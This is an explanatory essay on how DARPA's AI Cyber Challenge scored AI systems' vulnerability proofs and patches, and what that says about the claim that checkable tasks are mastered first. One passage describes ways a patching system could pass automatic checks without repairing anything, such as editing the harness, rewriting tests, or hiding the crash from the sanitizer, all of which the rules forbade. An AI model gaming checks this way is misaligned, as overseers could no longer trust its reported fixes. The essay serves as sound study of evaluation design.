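# How DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge checked its answers, and what its results can test

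## The competition and the claim it is used to support

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in other programs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Each team entered an autonomous program, called a cyber reasoning system, that used large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The rules forbade human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that finished second. In the final, the seven remaining systems together found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired most of those they found.

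Automatic checks did much of the scoring in the competition. This makes it a natural example to cite for the verifiability thesis, the claim that AI masters a task sooner the more easily and reliably people can check the answers. Whether the competition supports the thesis depends on the thesis's exact meaning and on what the checks could detect.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and oracles

A vulnerability is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware whose exploitation damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone reads data they should not see, alters it, or knocks a service out. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, takes this definition from the CVE programme, which gives publicly known flaws their reference numbers. Suppose a program opens a photograph, reads the picture's size from the file, and copies that much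 data into a space of fixed size. If the program never compares the two sizes, a file that gives too large a figure makes it write past the end of the space. The program may only crash, or it may run code supplied by the attacker who made the file.

A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. For the photograph program, adding one line that compares the sizes might be enough. Deleting the ability to open photographs would also stop the crash, and the CVE definition allows for removing a whole function as a last resort. In most cases users would not call that a repair, so anyone judging patches has to check whether the program still does its job.

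In software engineering, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle more narrowly, as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the program under test. The paper compares every real oracle with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that really is acceptable, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete, and where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is to have a person judge the behaviour.

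A crash detector is what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle. It works without any description of what the program is for, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. It rarely rejects a good run, so it is nearly complete. But it accepts every run that ends without a crash, even if the result is wrong, so it is far from sound.

Finding and patching are both "checkable", but this lopsidedness makes the check less reliable for patches. Someone looking for a vulnerability wants the detector to reject a run, and a single crash is strong evidence that something is wrong. Someone writing a patch needs the detector to accept the run, and acceptance is less trustworthy than rejection.

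### From Las Vegas to Las Vegas

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) announced the competition on 9 August 2023. Perri Adams, the DARPA programme manager, presented it the same day at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to provide expertise and access to their models. The Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, became an adviser on the challenges. The White House put the prizes at almost $20 million, while the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) gave $18.5 million. DARPA also offered $7 million to small businesses that wanted to compete. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds medical research, later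 joined as a partner, and the competition's software came to include programs that hospitals use.

DARPA held an earlier contest for autonomous hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *SoK*, a systematic study of AIxCC by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), calls the newer competition its spiritual successor, which replaced the purpose-built operating system with real software and added language models that did not exist during the first contest.

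By their count, 42 teams entered. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. According to DARPA (2024), the organisers tested the systems on software from five open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. The original plan allowed at most five finalists, but seven teams advanced, and each received $2 million.

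Three unscored exhibition rounds preceded the scored final in 2025. The final ran for around 143 hours and covered 53 challenge projects, each a version of real C or Java software. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in model credits to support the finalists. The organisers named the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. The table lists the teams in order of final score.

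| Team | System | Background | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Mixed: Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST, POSTECH | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Industry | $3 million |
| Theori | RoboDuck | Industry | $1.5 million |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic | none |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Academic | none |
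| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry | none |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement. DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million for teams that later integrated the technology into software in use.

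### The verifiability thesis

The best-known statement of the thesis is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei starts by observing that producing an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some answers are far harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

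These gaps can change, because preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests makes every later check easy. The AIxCC organisers did a good deal of this preparation when they planted flaws whose nature and location they knew.

From the asymmetry Wei draws "verifier's law". It has two parts. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is; and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose talk, since Wei offers no unit for either quantity. The substance lies in five conditions that make a task good to train on:

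1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, where a cruder one would only pass or fail them.

Most tests of AI don't meet the fifth condition, as Wei concedes, but averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems still gives a graded score.

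Wei explains the law through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes an attempt, receives a reward based on how well it did, and adjusts. A neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments. Fast checks allow more of them, and accurate checks make each one more informative. Wei therefore equates being able to check solutions with being able to build a training environment.

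Wei's evidence is weaker than the explanation. He relies largely on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure AI. Most are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. Wei adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that did not would struggle to become popular. He seems to regard this as support, but if researchers mostly measure progress where checking is easy, the progress they measure will be mostly on checkable tasks whether or not the thesis is true.

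His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and checks solutions to a single problem to find better ones. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Machine-learning researchers normally test whether a system can solve problems it has not seen, but AlphaEvolve doesn't need to, because the goal is one good answer to one open problem.

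Andrej Karpathy (2025) takes much the same view in *Verifiability*. Karpathy suggests that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could write down its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers of neural networks instead write down an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, so the best predictor is now whether a machine can score the attempts. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expects AI to improve quickly at tasks like mathematics and coding, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategic work, and work that depends on context and common sense. Skills that can't be checked automatically have to come from imitation or from training on other tasks, which may not carry over.

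Karpathy later qualified this. According to an interview summary that MarketNews republished, AI's abilities vary with both how verifiable a skill is and how much attention it gets in training. If laboratories put most effort into the skills they can check, verifiability and attention will rise together, and a good result will not show which of them caused it.

### Three claims under one name

Wei and Karpathy both run together claims that call for different evidence.

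The boldest is the sufficiency claim, that an easy and reliable check is enough for AI to soon master any solvable task. The second half of Wei's law is almost word for word the same. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, defends a more guarded version for exploits (working attacks that use a vulnerability), in which the check is necessary but not enough on its own. Heelan expects an organisation's output of exploits to come to depend on how much model use it can pay for, and names two requirements. An AI agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which takes suitable tools and a model with some baseline competence. It must also be able to verify its solution accurately, quickly and without human involvement.

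Heelan also points to tasks that do not fit the recipe well. An intruder moving through a live network cannot do all the searching beforehand, and one wrong move may expose the operation and end it. Success may be easy to recognize, but the intruder cannot fail safely and try again. Karpathy lists the ability to retry as a separate requirement, and people who speak of "verifiable tasks" often take it for granted.

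A solvable task with an excellent check would count against the sufficiency claim if AI remained poor at it despite serious effort. But a defender of the claim can answer any failure by saying that the task isn't solvable with present methods. If failures can be excused this way, successes are weaker evidence for the claim.

The ordering claim is that AI masters checkable tasks before uncheckable ones. Karpathy means this when he describes a "jagged" frontier. The claim does not cover how fast either group advances. Because it compares the two groups, results from checkable tasks alone are not enough to test it, however impressive they are. A test needs tasks from both groups that are as alike as possible in difficulty and in the data and effort developers have spent on them. It also needs a way to grade the uncheckable work, which usually means paying experts to judge it.

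The training claim is that checks speed up progress because developers train models against them. This is the first half of Wei's law, and Karpathy expresses the same idea when he talks about what an AI can "practice". But a check can also be useful without any training. A system can produce a hundred candidate answers, run the check on each and keep one that passes, without changing the underlying model. Heelan's argument relies only on this use of checks. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare models that differ in whether they were trained against the check, or give the same model a task with and without the check.

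One of these claims can be true while another is false. Checkable tasks might come first only because more data exists for them, in which case the ordering claim would be true and the training claim false. If a check were enough for rapid mastery but uncheckable tasks advanced just as rapidly, the sufficiency claim would be true and the ordering claim false.

### What people claim about cybersecurity

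The plainest application of the thesis to security is Epp's essay *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, subtitled "Verifiability is All You Need". Epp argues that the bottleneck in machine learning is verification, not generation, and quotes the first half of Wei's law, which is about ease of training. Epp uses this training claim to support the sufficiency claim in the subtitle, but checks can help training without being the only thing that matters.

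Some companies act on the training claim. Bugcrowd, a security firm, builds reinforcement learning environments that teach leading models to find, reproduce, exploit and patch bugs. Its chief AI and science officer, David Brumley (2026), argues in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that a crash alone is too poor a reward, and that training also needs graders that can tell discoveries apart and recognise deeper exploitation skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for training in cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, because their outcomes can be measured directly. But the paper also lists training agents to discover unknown vulnerabilities as underexplored. Its case is a forecast of what such training will do, based partly on the precedent of software engineering.

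Other writers attribute AI's skill at this work only partly to automatic checks, or explain it differently. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) notes that an exploit either works or fails, but he puts at least as much weight on what a model knows before it sees the target: the connections across vast bodies of source code, and every documented type of bug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, attributes AI's particular strength at finding vulnerabilities in public code to the large training datasets available. If training data is the main cause, AI should do well at finding vulnerabilities even where no automatic check exists.

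The competition is usually cited for a simpler claim, that AI can do the work at all. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites it that way, but wrongly credits "one AI system" with finding 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and patching 61%. Those were the pooled totals of all seven teams, and they were based on a count of 70 planted flaws that DARPA has since corrected to 63. DARPA's own ambition also concerned what AI could do, rather than whether its work could be checked. After the semifinal, Andrew Carney, who by then managed the programme, said that the agency had not known whether its hypothesis "would be proven", and went on to describe AI systems that could both identify and patch vulnerabilities.

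Using the competition to support the verifiability thesis requires inferring that the systems did well because their answers were easy to check. But the organisers needed automatic checks to hold the contest in the form they chose. Zhang and colleagues record that five of the 53 projects in the final did not count towards the score because they lacked a harness, the small program that feeds a test input to the software. Tasks without a means of checking were therefore excluded before anyone could see how AI would score on them. This raises the question of whether success on tasks chosen for their checks can count as evidence for the sufficiency, ordering or training claims.

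## How a vulnerability was proved

For the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that makes a "harness-reachable crash" possible, meaning that some input, fed in through one of the supplied harnesses, crashes the program. DARPA used this definition in place of the CVE definition, which takes judgement to apply, because a computer can observe a crash. The check could hardly be wrong under the contest's own definition, though it can be wrong about vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense.

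### From source code to verdict

An ordinary program takes input through files, network connections, menus and keystrokes. A harness is a short function that instead takes a single input, a string of bytes, and passes it to one part of the software. A harness for the photograph program might pass the bytes directly to the routine that reads the picture's size, without using the program's windows or buttons. Zhang and colleagues count 301 harnesses across the 24 projects used in the scored tasks. Several projects had only one, while nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, had 55.

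The format comes from fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has done this for open-source projects since 2016. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's account of its system, credits the service with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The organisers built the final on OSS-Fuzz and added projects to it where needed, so much of the checking software was years older than the contest.

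In the final, a proof of vulnerability went through five steps:

1. The organisers sent each system the source code, a deadline, the harnesses, and tools for building and running them.
2. The system looked for an input that made the program fail. When it had one, it submitted the bytes, the name of the harness, and the build settings, including the sanitizer if it had used one.
3. The organisers' server checked straight away that the submission was complete.
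4. The server ran the bytes through the named harness on the vulnerable build. It accepted the proof if the crash recurred reliably and rejected it otherwise.
5. After the round, the organisers grouped the proofs that exposed the same flaw. They could also review any submission by hand.

A system proved a vulnerability by submitting input bytes that exposed a problem in the project's code. A harness is itself a program and can have its own bugs, so exposing a problem only in the harness was not enough. The system did not have to explain the flaw, point to it in the code or describe how an attacker might use it.

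Every system had the source code, the build tools and the harnesses, so it could run nearly all of the crash test itself before submitting anything. The test was also fairly quick. Zhang and colleagues give build times of between 16 seconds and just over eight minutes, and one build can be used to test any number of inputs. The crash test therefore easily met Wei's conditions that checks be fast and that many can be run at once.

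The organisers' checks differed slightly from those of the competing systems. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. One planted flaw in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. Zhang and colleagues found that systems trying each input only once threw away valid proofs of this flaw.

### What AddressSanitizer detects in C

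Memory errors in C often have no immediate visible effect. A program that writes past the end of a buffer (a space set aside for data) may overwrite something it never uses again and then finish normally. AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer for C, stops the program when it detects such an error.

AddressSanitizer has the compiler add checking code to the program, and it replaces the standard routines that reserve, release and copy memory. It surrounds buffers with strips of forbidden memory called redzones. It also keeps a table, called shadow memory, that records which bytes the program may use. Each byte of the table describes eight bytes of the program's memory. Zero means the program may use all eight, a number from one to seven means it may use only that many from the start, and a negative number means it may use none. The added code checks the table before the program reads or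 writes memory. If the access is forbidden, AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints a report.

The same table helps catch misuse of memory the program has already released. AddressSanitizer marks a released block as forbidden and delays its reuse. If the program accesses the block during that time, AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free, and if the program releases it again, a double free.

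A toy example shows the whole check. The function below reads a name from a message. The message's first byte gives the length of the name, and the name follows.

```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 1) return;
    size_t n = data[0];
    if (n > size - 1) return;
    memcpy(name, data + 1, n);
    show_name(name, n);
}
```

The function reserves 16 bytes for the name. Its second `if` compares the stated length with the size of the message, so the function never reads past the message's end. But the function never compares the stated length with those 16 bytes. A harness for this function needs only one line, which passes the input to `read_name`.

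A 16-byte name fits in the buffer. Suppose instead that a message has 18 bytes, the first with the value 17 and the rest the letter A. In an ordinary build, the program writes the last A just past the end of the buffer. If that byte lands in unused padding, the program keeps running normally.

In a build with AddressSanitizer, two zeros in the shadow memory represent the 16 bytes of `name`, and the next entry marks a redzone. AddressSanitizer's version of `memcpy`, the copying routine, checks the full range before it writes, detects that the seventeenth byte falls in the redzone, and stops the program. Its report gives the type of error (a stack buffer overflow), the size of the attempted write (17 bytes), and the chain of function calls from the harness through `read_name` to `memcpy`. The 18-byte input, submitted with the harness's name and the choice of sanitizer, would be a complete proof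 of vulnerability. Real proofs can be cruder, and Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* includes an overflow that the system triggered with about 64,000 As.

Other sanitizers cover other errors in C. MemorySanitizer reports when a program acts on a value that it never set. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store. AddressSanitizer reports neither, so an input can be a valid proof in one build and trigger no report in another. The organisers planted an undefined-behaviour flaw in the video decoder dav1d. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, according to Zhang and colleagues, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

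### Jazzer and the other signals

Java checks every array access at run time and raises an exception when an index is out of range, so the toy function's mistake would not corrupt memory in Java. Many serious flaws in Java programs instead let an outsider's input make the program do something dangerous. Jazzer, the fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses for Java, has detectors for these flaws.

The detectors intercept calls to sensitive functions in the Java libraries and examine the arguments the program passes. For command injection, Jazzer reports an attempt to run an operating-system command with a marker name that could only have come from the input. Other detectors cover file paths that lead where they shouldn't, network connections to a destination the attacker chose, unsafe loading of stored objects, and database queries that the input has altered.

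One of the file-path flaws was in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files. DARPA's *Arch Assembly Full*, the organisers' notes on a POI task, describes a tool that unpacks the contents of an Office container file. The tool takes each file's name from the container without checking it, so an attacker can choose a name that puts the file elsewhere on the disk. Java does not treat this as an error, because the program has only written a file. It counts as a failure only because Jazzer's developers wrote a rule against it.

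A report from one of these detectors can be stronger evidence of danger than a report of a memory error. If the input controls which command the program runs, the attack has almost been carried out. A memory error report shows that the program accessed memory it shouldn't have, but not whether an attacker could exploit the error.

In the semifinal, a proof had to trigger a sanitizer, but the final's rules also accepted other failures. Kim and colleagues list crashes, exceptions, and timeouts in tasks where the organisers had enabled them. *Two-year Recap* (2025), a memoir by lkmidas of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, adds running out of memory.

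The POI task used several of these signals. The organisers planted one flaw by removing a limit on the number of records and a test for the end of the file, so that a bad file could keep the program reading. Another flaw made the program reserve as much memory as the file specified. Two more were backdoors triggered by a particular sheet name in a spreadsheet. One crashed the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, and the other shut it down with an ordinary library call, `Runtime.halt`. The organisers included these two partly to confirm that Jazzer would report such events.

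### Tasks built around a code change

The final had two types of scored task. In a full-scan task, the system searched the whole codebase, and any flaw it could reach through a harness counted. In a delta-scan task, the system received an earlier version of the code and a proposed change, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. A maintainer faces the same problem when deciding whether to accept a contribution. Zhang and colleagues count 16 full-scan tasks and 32 delta-scan tasks, with the planted flaws split almost evenly between the two types.

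In a delta-scan task, the input had to crash the new version but not the earlier one. Suppose the earlier version of `read_name` contained the line `if (n > 16) return;` and the change deleted it. The 18-byte message would cause no crash in the earlier version but would trigger a report in the new one. The two builds differ only by the change, so the change must be responsible. If both versions crashed, the flaw would be old, and a system could have found it without looking at the change. Kim and colleagues confirm that flaws already demonstrable in the earlier version did not score.

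The faulty line could still be older than the change. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a change may simply switch on a feature that exposes a mistake elsewhere. For example, `read_name` might have lacked its length check for years while nothing called it, until the change added the first call. The two runs would give the same result as before, even though the change did not edit `read_name`. Passing the test therefore shows that the change made the crash possible, but not where the mistake is.

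The comparison can also reject an input that would otherwise trigger a new flaw. If the input triggers an old flaw first, both versions crash at the same place, before reaching the new one.

Delta-scan tasks gave the systems a strong hint about where to look. Zhang and colleagues counted from 163 to 1,407 lines in the changes that contained planted flaws, while the largest project, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code. Success on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a system can search a large codebase than success on a full scan.

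### Naming the commit

In the semifinal, the systems had to identify the change that introduced a flaw themselves. Developers record a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved change with its own identifier. The organisers replaced each project's history with one large starting commit and a series of smaller ones that they had written or adapted. They put each planted flaw into a different one of the later commits.

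DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required systems to name, with every input, the commit that had introduced the flaw and the sanitizer that would report it. Together, these made up a "proof of understanding". Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes draft rules under which an input scored if it triggered the sanitizer that the system had named. DARPA added the commit requirement after public comment.

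The requirement tested less than its name implied, because a system could answer correctly by searching, without understanding the flaw. As Google (2024) pointed out, a program can produce both statements mechanically once it has an input that causes a crash. It reads the sanitizer's name from the report. To find the commit that introduced the flaw, it bisects the history by running the input on the version halfway through. If that version crashes, the commit is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. The program repeats this on the remaining half until one candidate is left, which takes about ten runs for a history of 1,000 commits. Each run uses the same crash test that the system needed to find the input.

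For the final, DARPA stopped asking teams to name the commit that introduced a flaw and kept the sanitizer only as a build setting. The organisers supplied the change in delta-scan tasks, and full-scan tasks had no series of changes to search. Without the commit, the organisers needed another way to recognise duplicates. Each commit had contained at most one planted flaw, so two inputs that correctly named the same commit had exposed the same flaw.

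### When two crashes are one flaw

A fuzzer that finds one crashing input usually finds many more. After a failure on its main scheduling machine, Lacrosse's system produced little except proofs of a single planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 1,200 of them. If each proof had counted as a discovery, the score would not have reflected how many different flaws the system found.

Grouping crashes by signature is the obvious method, but it can split one flaw into several groups. A signature is typically the type of error plus the last few functions in the chain of calls, and one flaw can have several. Suppose that a program's login and registration code both call `read_name`. An overlong name crashes the program through either route, and the two reports show different chains of calls, although the same missing comparison causes both crashes.

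The organisers planted flaws with this property. *Littoral Bonsai*, DARPA's notes on the systemd task, describes a double free that three harnesses can trigger. In a fourth harness, the same flaw makes the program fail an internal assertion, so even the type of error differs. A double free also has no obvious location, because the mistake may be in the first free, the second, or the code that should have recorded that the memory was already freed.

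The detectors can add to the problem. The notes to DARPA's *OSS-Fuzz-AIxCC*, the competition's version of OSS-Fuzz, record a change to the command-injection detector made partly to prevent an unintended "crash-state explosion".

Several flaws can also share one signature. Suppose `read_name` then copied a surname into a second 16-byte buffer with the same mistake. Both overflows would show the same type of error and the same chain of functions, and would differ only in line number. The organisers planted five such overflows in one function of the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, and Zhang and colleagues found that systems with coarse grouping rules counted them as one.

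Timeouts are even harder to tell apart, because the reports for different endless loops look nearly identical. In the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered timeout also kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach other flaws.

In the final, DARPA combined several methods to identify duplicates, including comparing the crashes themselves and what its rules call "designed-patch deduplication". Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes the same two ideas in the company's own system, which first grouped inputs with similar call chains and then grouped inputs that the same patch stopped. The second method works well on the toy example, where adding the missing comparison to `read_name` stops the crashes from both logging in and registering, so both come from the same flaw. The surname overflow still happens after that patch, so it must be a separate flaw.

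Patches can separate one flaw from another only if they are narrow. A patch that rejected every message would stop all three crashes, so the two flaws behind them would be counted as one. In shadowsocks-libev, some systems recognised the repeated mistake and fixed every instance of it with a single patch. This was sensible engineering, but such a patch doesn't help to count the flaws.

Comparing crashes can also go wrong by merging flaws that have different causes. lkmidas recalls that this happened both when the team 42-b3yond-6ug tried the organisers' method of matching call chains and when it tried a language model.

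Under DARPA's rules, each group of inputs then counted as one vulnerability. The rules give an example that sorts ten inputs, seven from four teams and three from the organisers, into four vulnerabilities. The grouping also affected how the organisers judged patches, because a patch had to stop every input in a group. For planted flaws, the organisers could compare the groups with a list of what they had planted. For real vulnerabilities, they had no such list and no patch prepared in advance, so a count of real vulnerabilities depends much more on the grouping method.

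### Harmless crashes and silent flaws

Some crashes that meet DARPA's definition would not concern a security team. The sheet-name backdoors in Apache POI are a borderline case. A file that shuts down the program is a real attack on availability if the program runs on a server that converts spreadsheets for thousands of customers, but a laptop owner can reopen the program and delete the file. The severity of most timeouts and memory failures also depends on where the software runs, and the harness contains no information about that.

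A harness can also reach code in a way that no attacker could. If every caller of `read_name` in the real program first checks that the name is short enough, no message from outside can cause the overflow. A harness that calls the function directly skips those checks and crashes. The rule against flaws in the harness doesn't clearly cover this case, because the comparison is missing from the project's own code. A maintainer might welcome the report as a warning about fragile code but decline to call the flaw a vulnerability.

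Missed flaws are a more serious error, because they leave no report to review. Some are memory errors that a sanitizer's method doesn't cover. AddressSanitizer puts redzones around whole objects, but not between the fields inside them. If the 16-byte name belonged to a larger record whose next byte recorded whether the user was an administrator, the seventeenth byte of an overlong name would overwrite that setting. AddressSanitizer would report nothing, since the program may legitimately write anywhere in the record. This flaw would be more dangerous than the original, which might have overwritten only padding. AddressSanitizer can also miss a write that jumps over the redzone and lands in another valid object.

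Other flaws involve no forbidden operation. For example, a function might delete a document by its number without checking whether the user owns it. Any user could then delete anyone's documents, and every run would end normally. A payment routine that applies a discount twice would also end normally. To detect either flaw, someone has to state what the program should do, such as who may delete which documents or what the price should be. Command injection doesn't have this problem because the rule that outside input must not choose which command runs holds for almost every program, while rules about permissions differ from one program to the next.

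Such flaws can be checked in principle. A developer could write a harness that logs in as one user, tries to delete another user's document, and deliberately crashes if the attempt succeeds. The permission flaw would then be as easy to check as a buffer overflow, but only because a person had first worked out the rule and written it down. Which flaws could be checked in AIxCC therefore depended partly on which rules people had already built into tools. This matters for the verifiability thesis, which treats checkability as a property of the task. If toolmakers began with the flaws that were easiest to define, the flaws with good checks may also be the simpler ones, and AI might have mastered them first because they were simpler.

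The last gap is code that no harness reaches. DARPA warned the semifinalists that the harnesses would not run all of a project's code. Even an obvious overflow in the unreached code could not earn points as a discovery, because a system had no harness through which to send an input that triggered it. If a full scan finds nothing in a part of the program, that part may be sound, or the harnesses may never have run it.

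None of these silent flaws could lower the discovery rate. The organisers designed the planted flaws to cause a crash when run through a harness, so the check could have reported even those the systems missed. The rate measures how well the systems searched for failures that a detector would recognise, not what proportion of all security flaws in those projects they would have found.

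## How a patch was judged

DARPA's rules for the final required a patch to remove the vulnerability and preserve the software's intended functionality. The organisers could check for the vulnerability with the same crash test they used for discoveries. To check whether the program still worked, they needed functionality tests, which run the program on ordinary tasks and compare the results with what a developer expected.

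### From submission to verdict

A system submitted each patch as a diff, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. In the semifinal, every patch had to accompany a proof of vulnerability from the same system. The final dropped this requirement, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, had put systems that were strong at patching but weak at discovery at a disadvantage. The organisers judged a patch in five steps:

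1. They applied the diff to the source code. In a delta-scan task, they applied the proposed change first and the patch after it.
2. They built the patched program and its harnesses.
3. They ran all the available functionality tests.
4. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on the known proofs of vulnerability. A patch repaired a flaw only if it stopped the crash for every proof in that flaw's group.
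5. After the round, they could review the patch by hand for quality and integrity.

The absence of a crash is evidence that a patch works only if the patched program built and ran. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records three possible outcomes when its system replays an attack on a patched program: the attack works, the patch blocks it, or the run is inconclusive, for example because the build failed. With only the first two outcomes, a broken harness could be mistaken for a successful repair.

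The organisers tested each patch alone against the original code, so a pass does not show that two patches work together.

Some changes could pass the automatic steps without repairing anything. A system might edit the harness so that it discards the dangerous input, rewrite the tests, or run the faulty code in a separate process where the sanitizer doesn't detect the crash. DARPA's rules forbade all three, along with unrealistic repairs such as fixing a double free by deleting every call that releases memory. Enforcing the ban on unrealistic repairs takes judgement, because deleting one such call may be the right repair.

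### Three patches for the toy function

The toy function `read_name` copies a name into a 16-byte buffer without checking that it fits. Suppose the message format allows names of up to 16 bytes, and the program should ignore any message with a longer one. Each of the following lines, added on its own just before the copy, prevents the overflow:

```c
if (n > 8) return;     /* the 8-byte limit  */
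if (n > 16) n = 16;    /* truncation        */
if (n > 16) return;    /* the 16-byte limit */
```

The 8-byte limit stops the 18-byte message that proved the vulnerability, because the function returns before it copies anything. But the limit also rejects valid names. A functionality test that sends the 11-letter name Bartholomew and checks that the program displays it will fail. If the developers had tested only short names like Ann, the patch would pass.

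Truncation keeps only the first 16 bytes of a long name. The program would record Alexandra Robinson as Alexandra Robins, who may be a different user. The program doesn't crash, and it still handles every valid name correctly. Only a test that sends an overlong name and checks that the program ignores it would reveal the mistake.

The 16-byte limit accepts every valid name and rejects the rest, as the format requires. The table is based on the assumption that the functionality tests include the name Bartholomew but no overlong name.

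| Check | Could a system run it before submitting? | 8-byte limit | Truncation | 16-byte limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch applies | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The program builds | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Functionality tests | Sometimes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The system's own proofs | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proofs from other teams and the organisers | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
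| Correct under the message format | No automatic check | No | No | Yes |

The last row depends on the maximum name length the format allows, which the code doesn't show. If that were 255 bytes, the largest length one byte can express, the 16-byte limit would reject valid names and the right patch would enlarge the buffer. The results in the other rows would stay the same.

### Visible and hidden checks

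A competing system could apply its patch, build the program and replay its own proofs before it submitted anything, so these were solver-side checks. The functionality tests were harder to classify. Under DARPA's rules, they could include all of a project's existing public tests and tests the organisers had written for the task, and a system might or might not receive a standard way to run them. While the final was running, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that challenges came with functionality tests "in many cases", which implies that some did not.

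Even without direct access to these tests, a system could check with the competition's server whether a patch had passed. A patch that failed only the functionality tests did not count against the system's accuracy. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise a patch after a failed test, and that a system might be unable to run the tests itself. A system that submitted the 8-byte limit could therefore find out that the patch had failed and try another.

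Only the organisers could test a patch against other teams' proofs, and they did so after the deadline, when a system could no longer respond. A fourth patch, `if (n == 17) return;`, blocks only names of exactly 17 bytes. It stops the 18-byte message, but another team's message with a 40-byte name would still overflow the buffer. In the semifinal, the organisers tested each patch against a single proof, so a patch like this could have passed. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that the new rule encouraged teams to repair the underlying cause instead of filtering out one input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that the rule also meant one team's proofs could defeat another team's patches.

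This check was stricter for some flaws than for others. If several teams had reached a flaw by different routes, a patch had to block all of them. If only one system had found the flaw, its patch was tested only against that system's own proofs and any the organisers had prepared, and they had prepared none for real vulnerabilities. The check could also reject a good patch. If the organisers' grouping method mistakenly merged two flaws, a program with one of them correctly patched would still crash on proofs of the other.

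### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a crash

Running a single input is enough to check a proof of vulnerability. A patch is correct only if no input triggers the flaw and every legitimate input still produces the right result. Replaying a proof checks one dangerous input, and a functionality test checks one legitimate input, so even many passing tests leave other inputs untried.

The toy function alone has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible names of exactly 16 bytes, but it treats them all alike, so two tests would be enough to tell the three patches apart. One would check that the program displays a 16-byte name, and the other that it ignores a 17-byte name. But whoever chooses those tests has to know that 16 bytes is the limit and what the program should do with longer names, and anyone who knows that could already write the correct patch.

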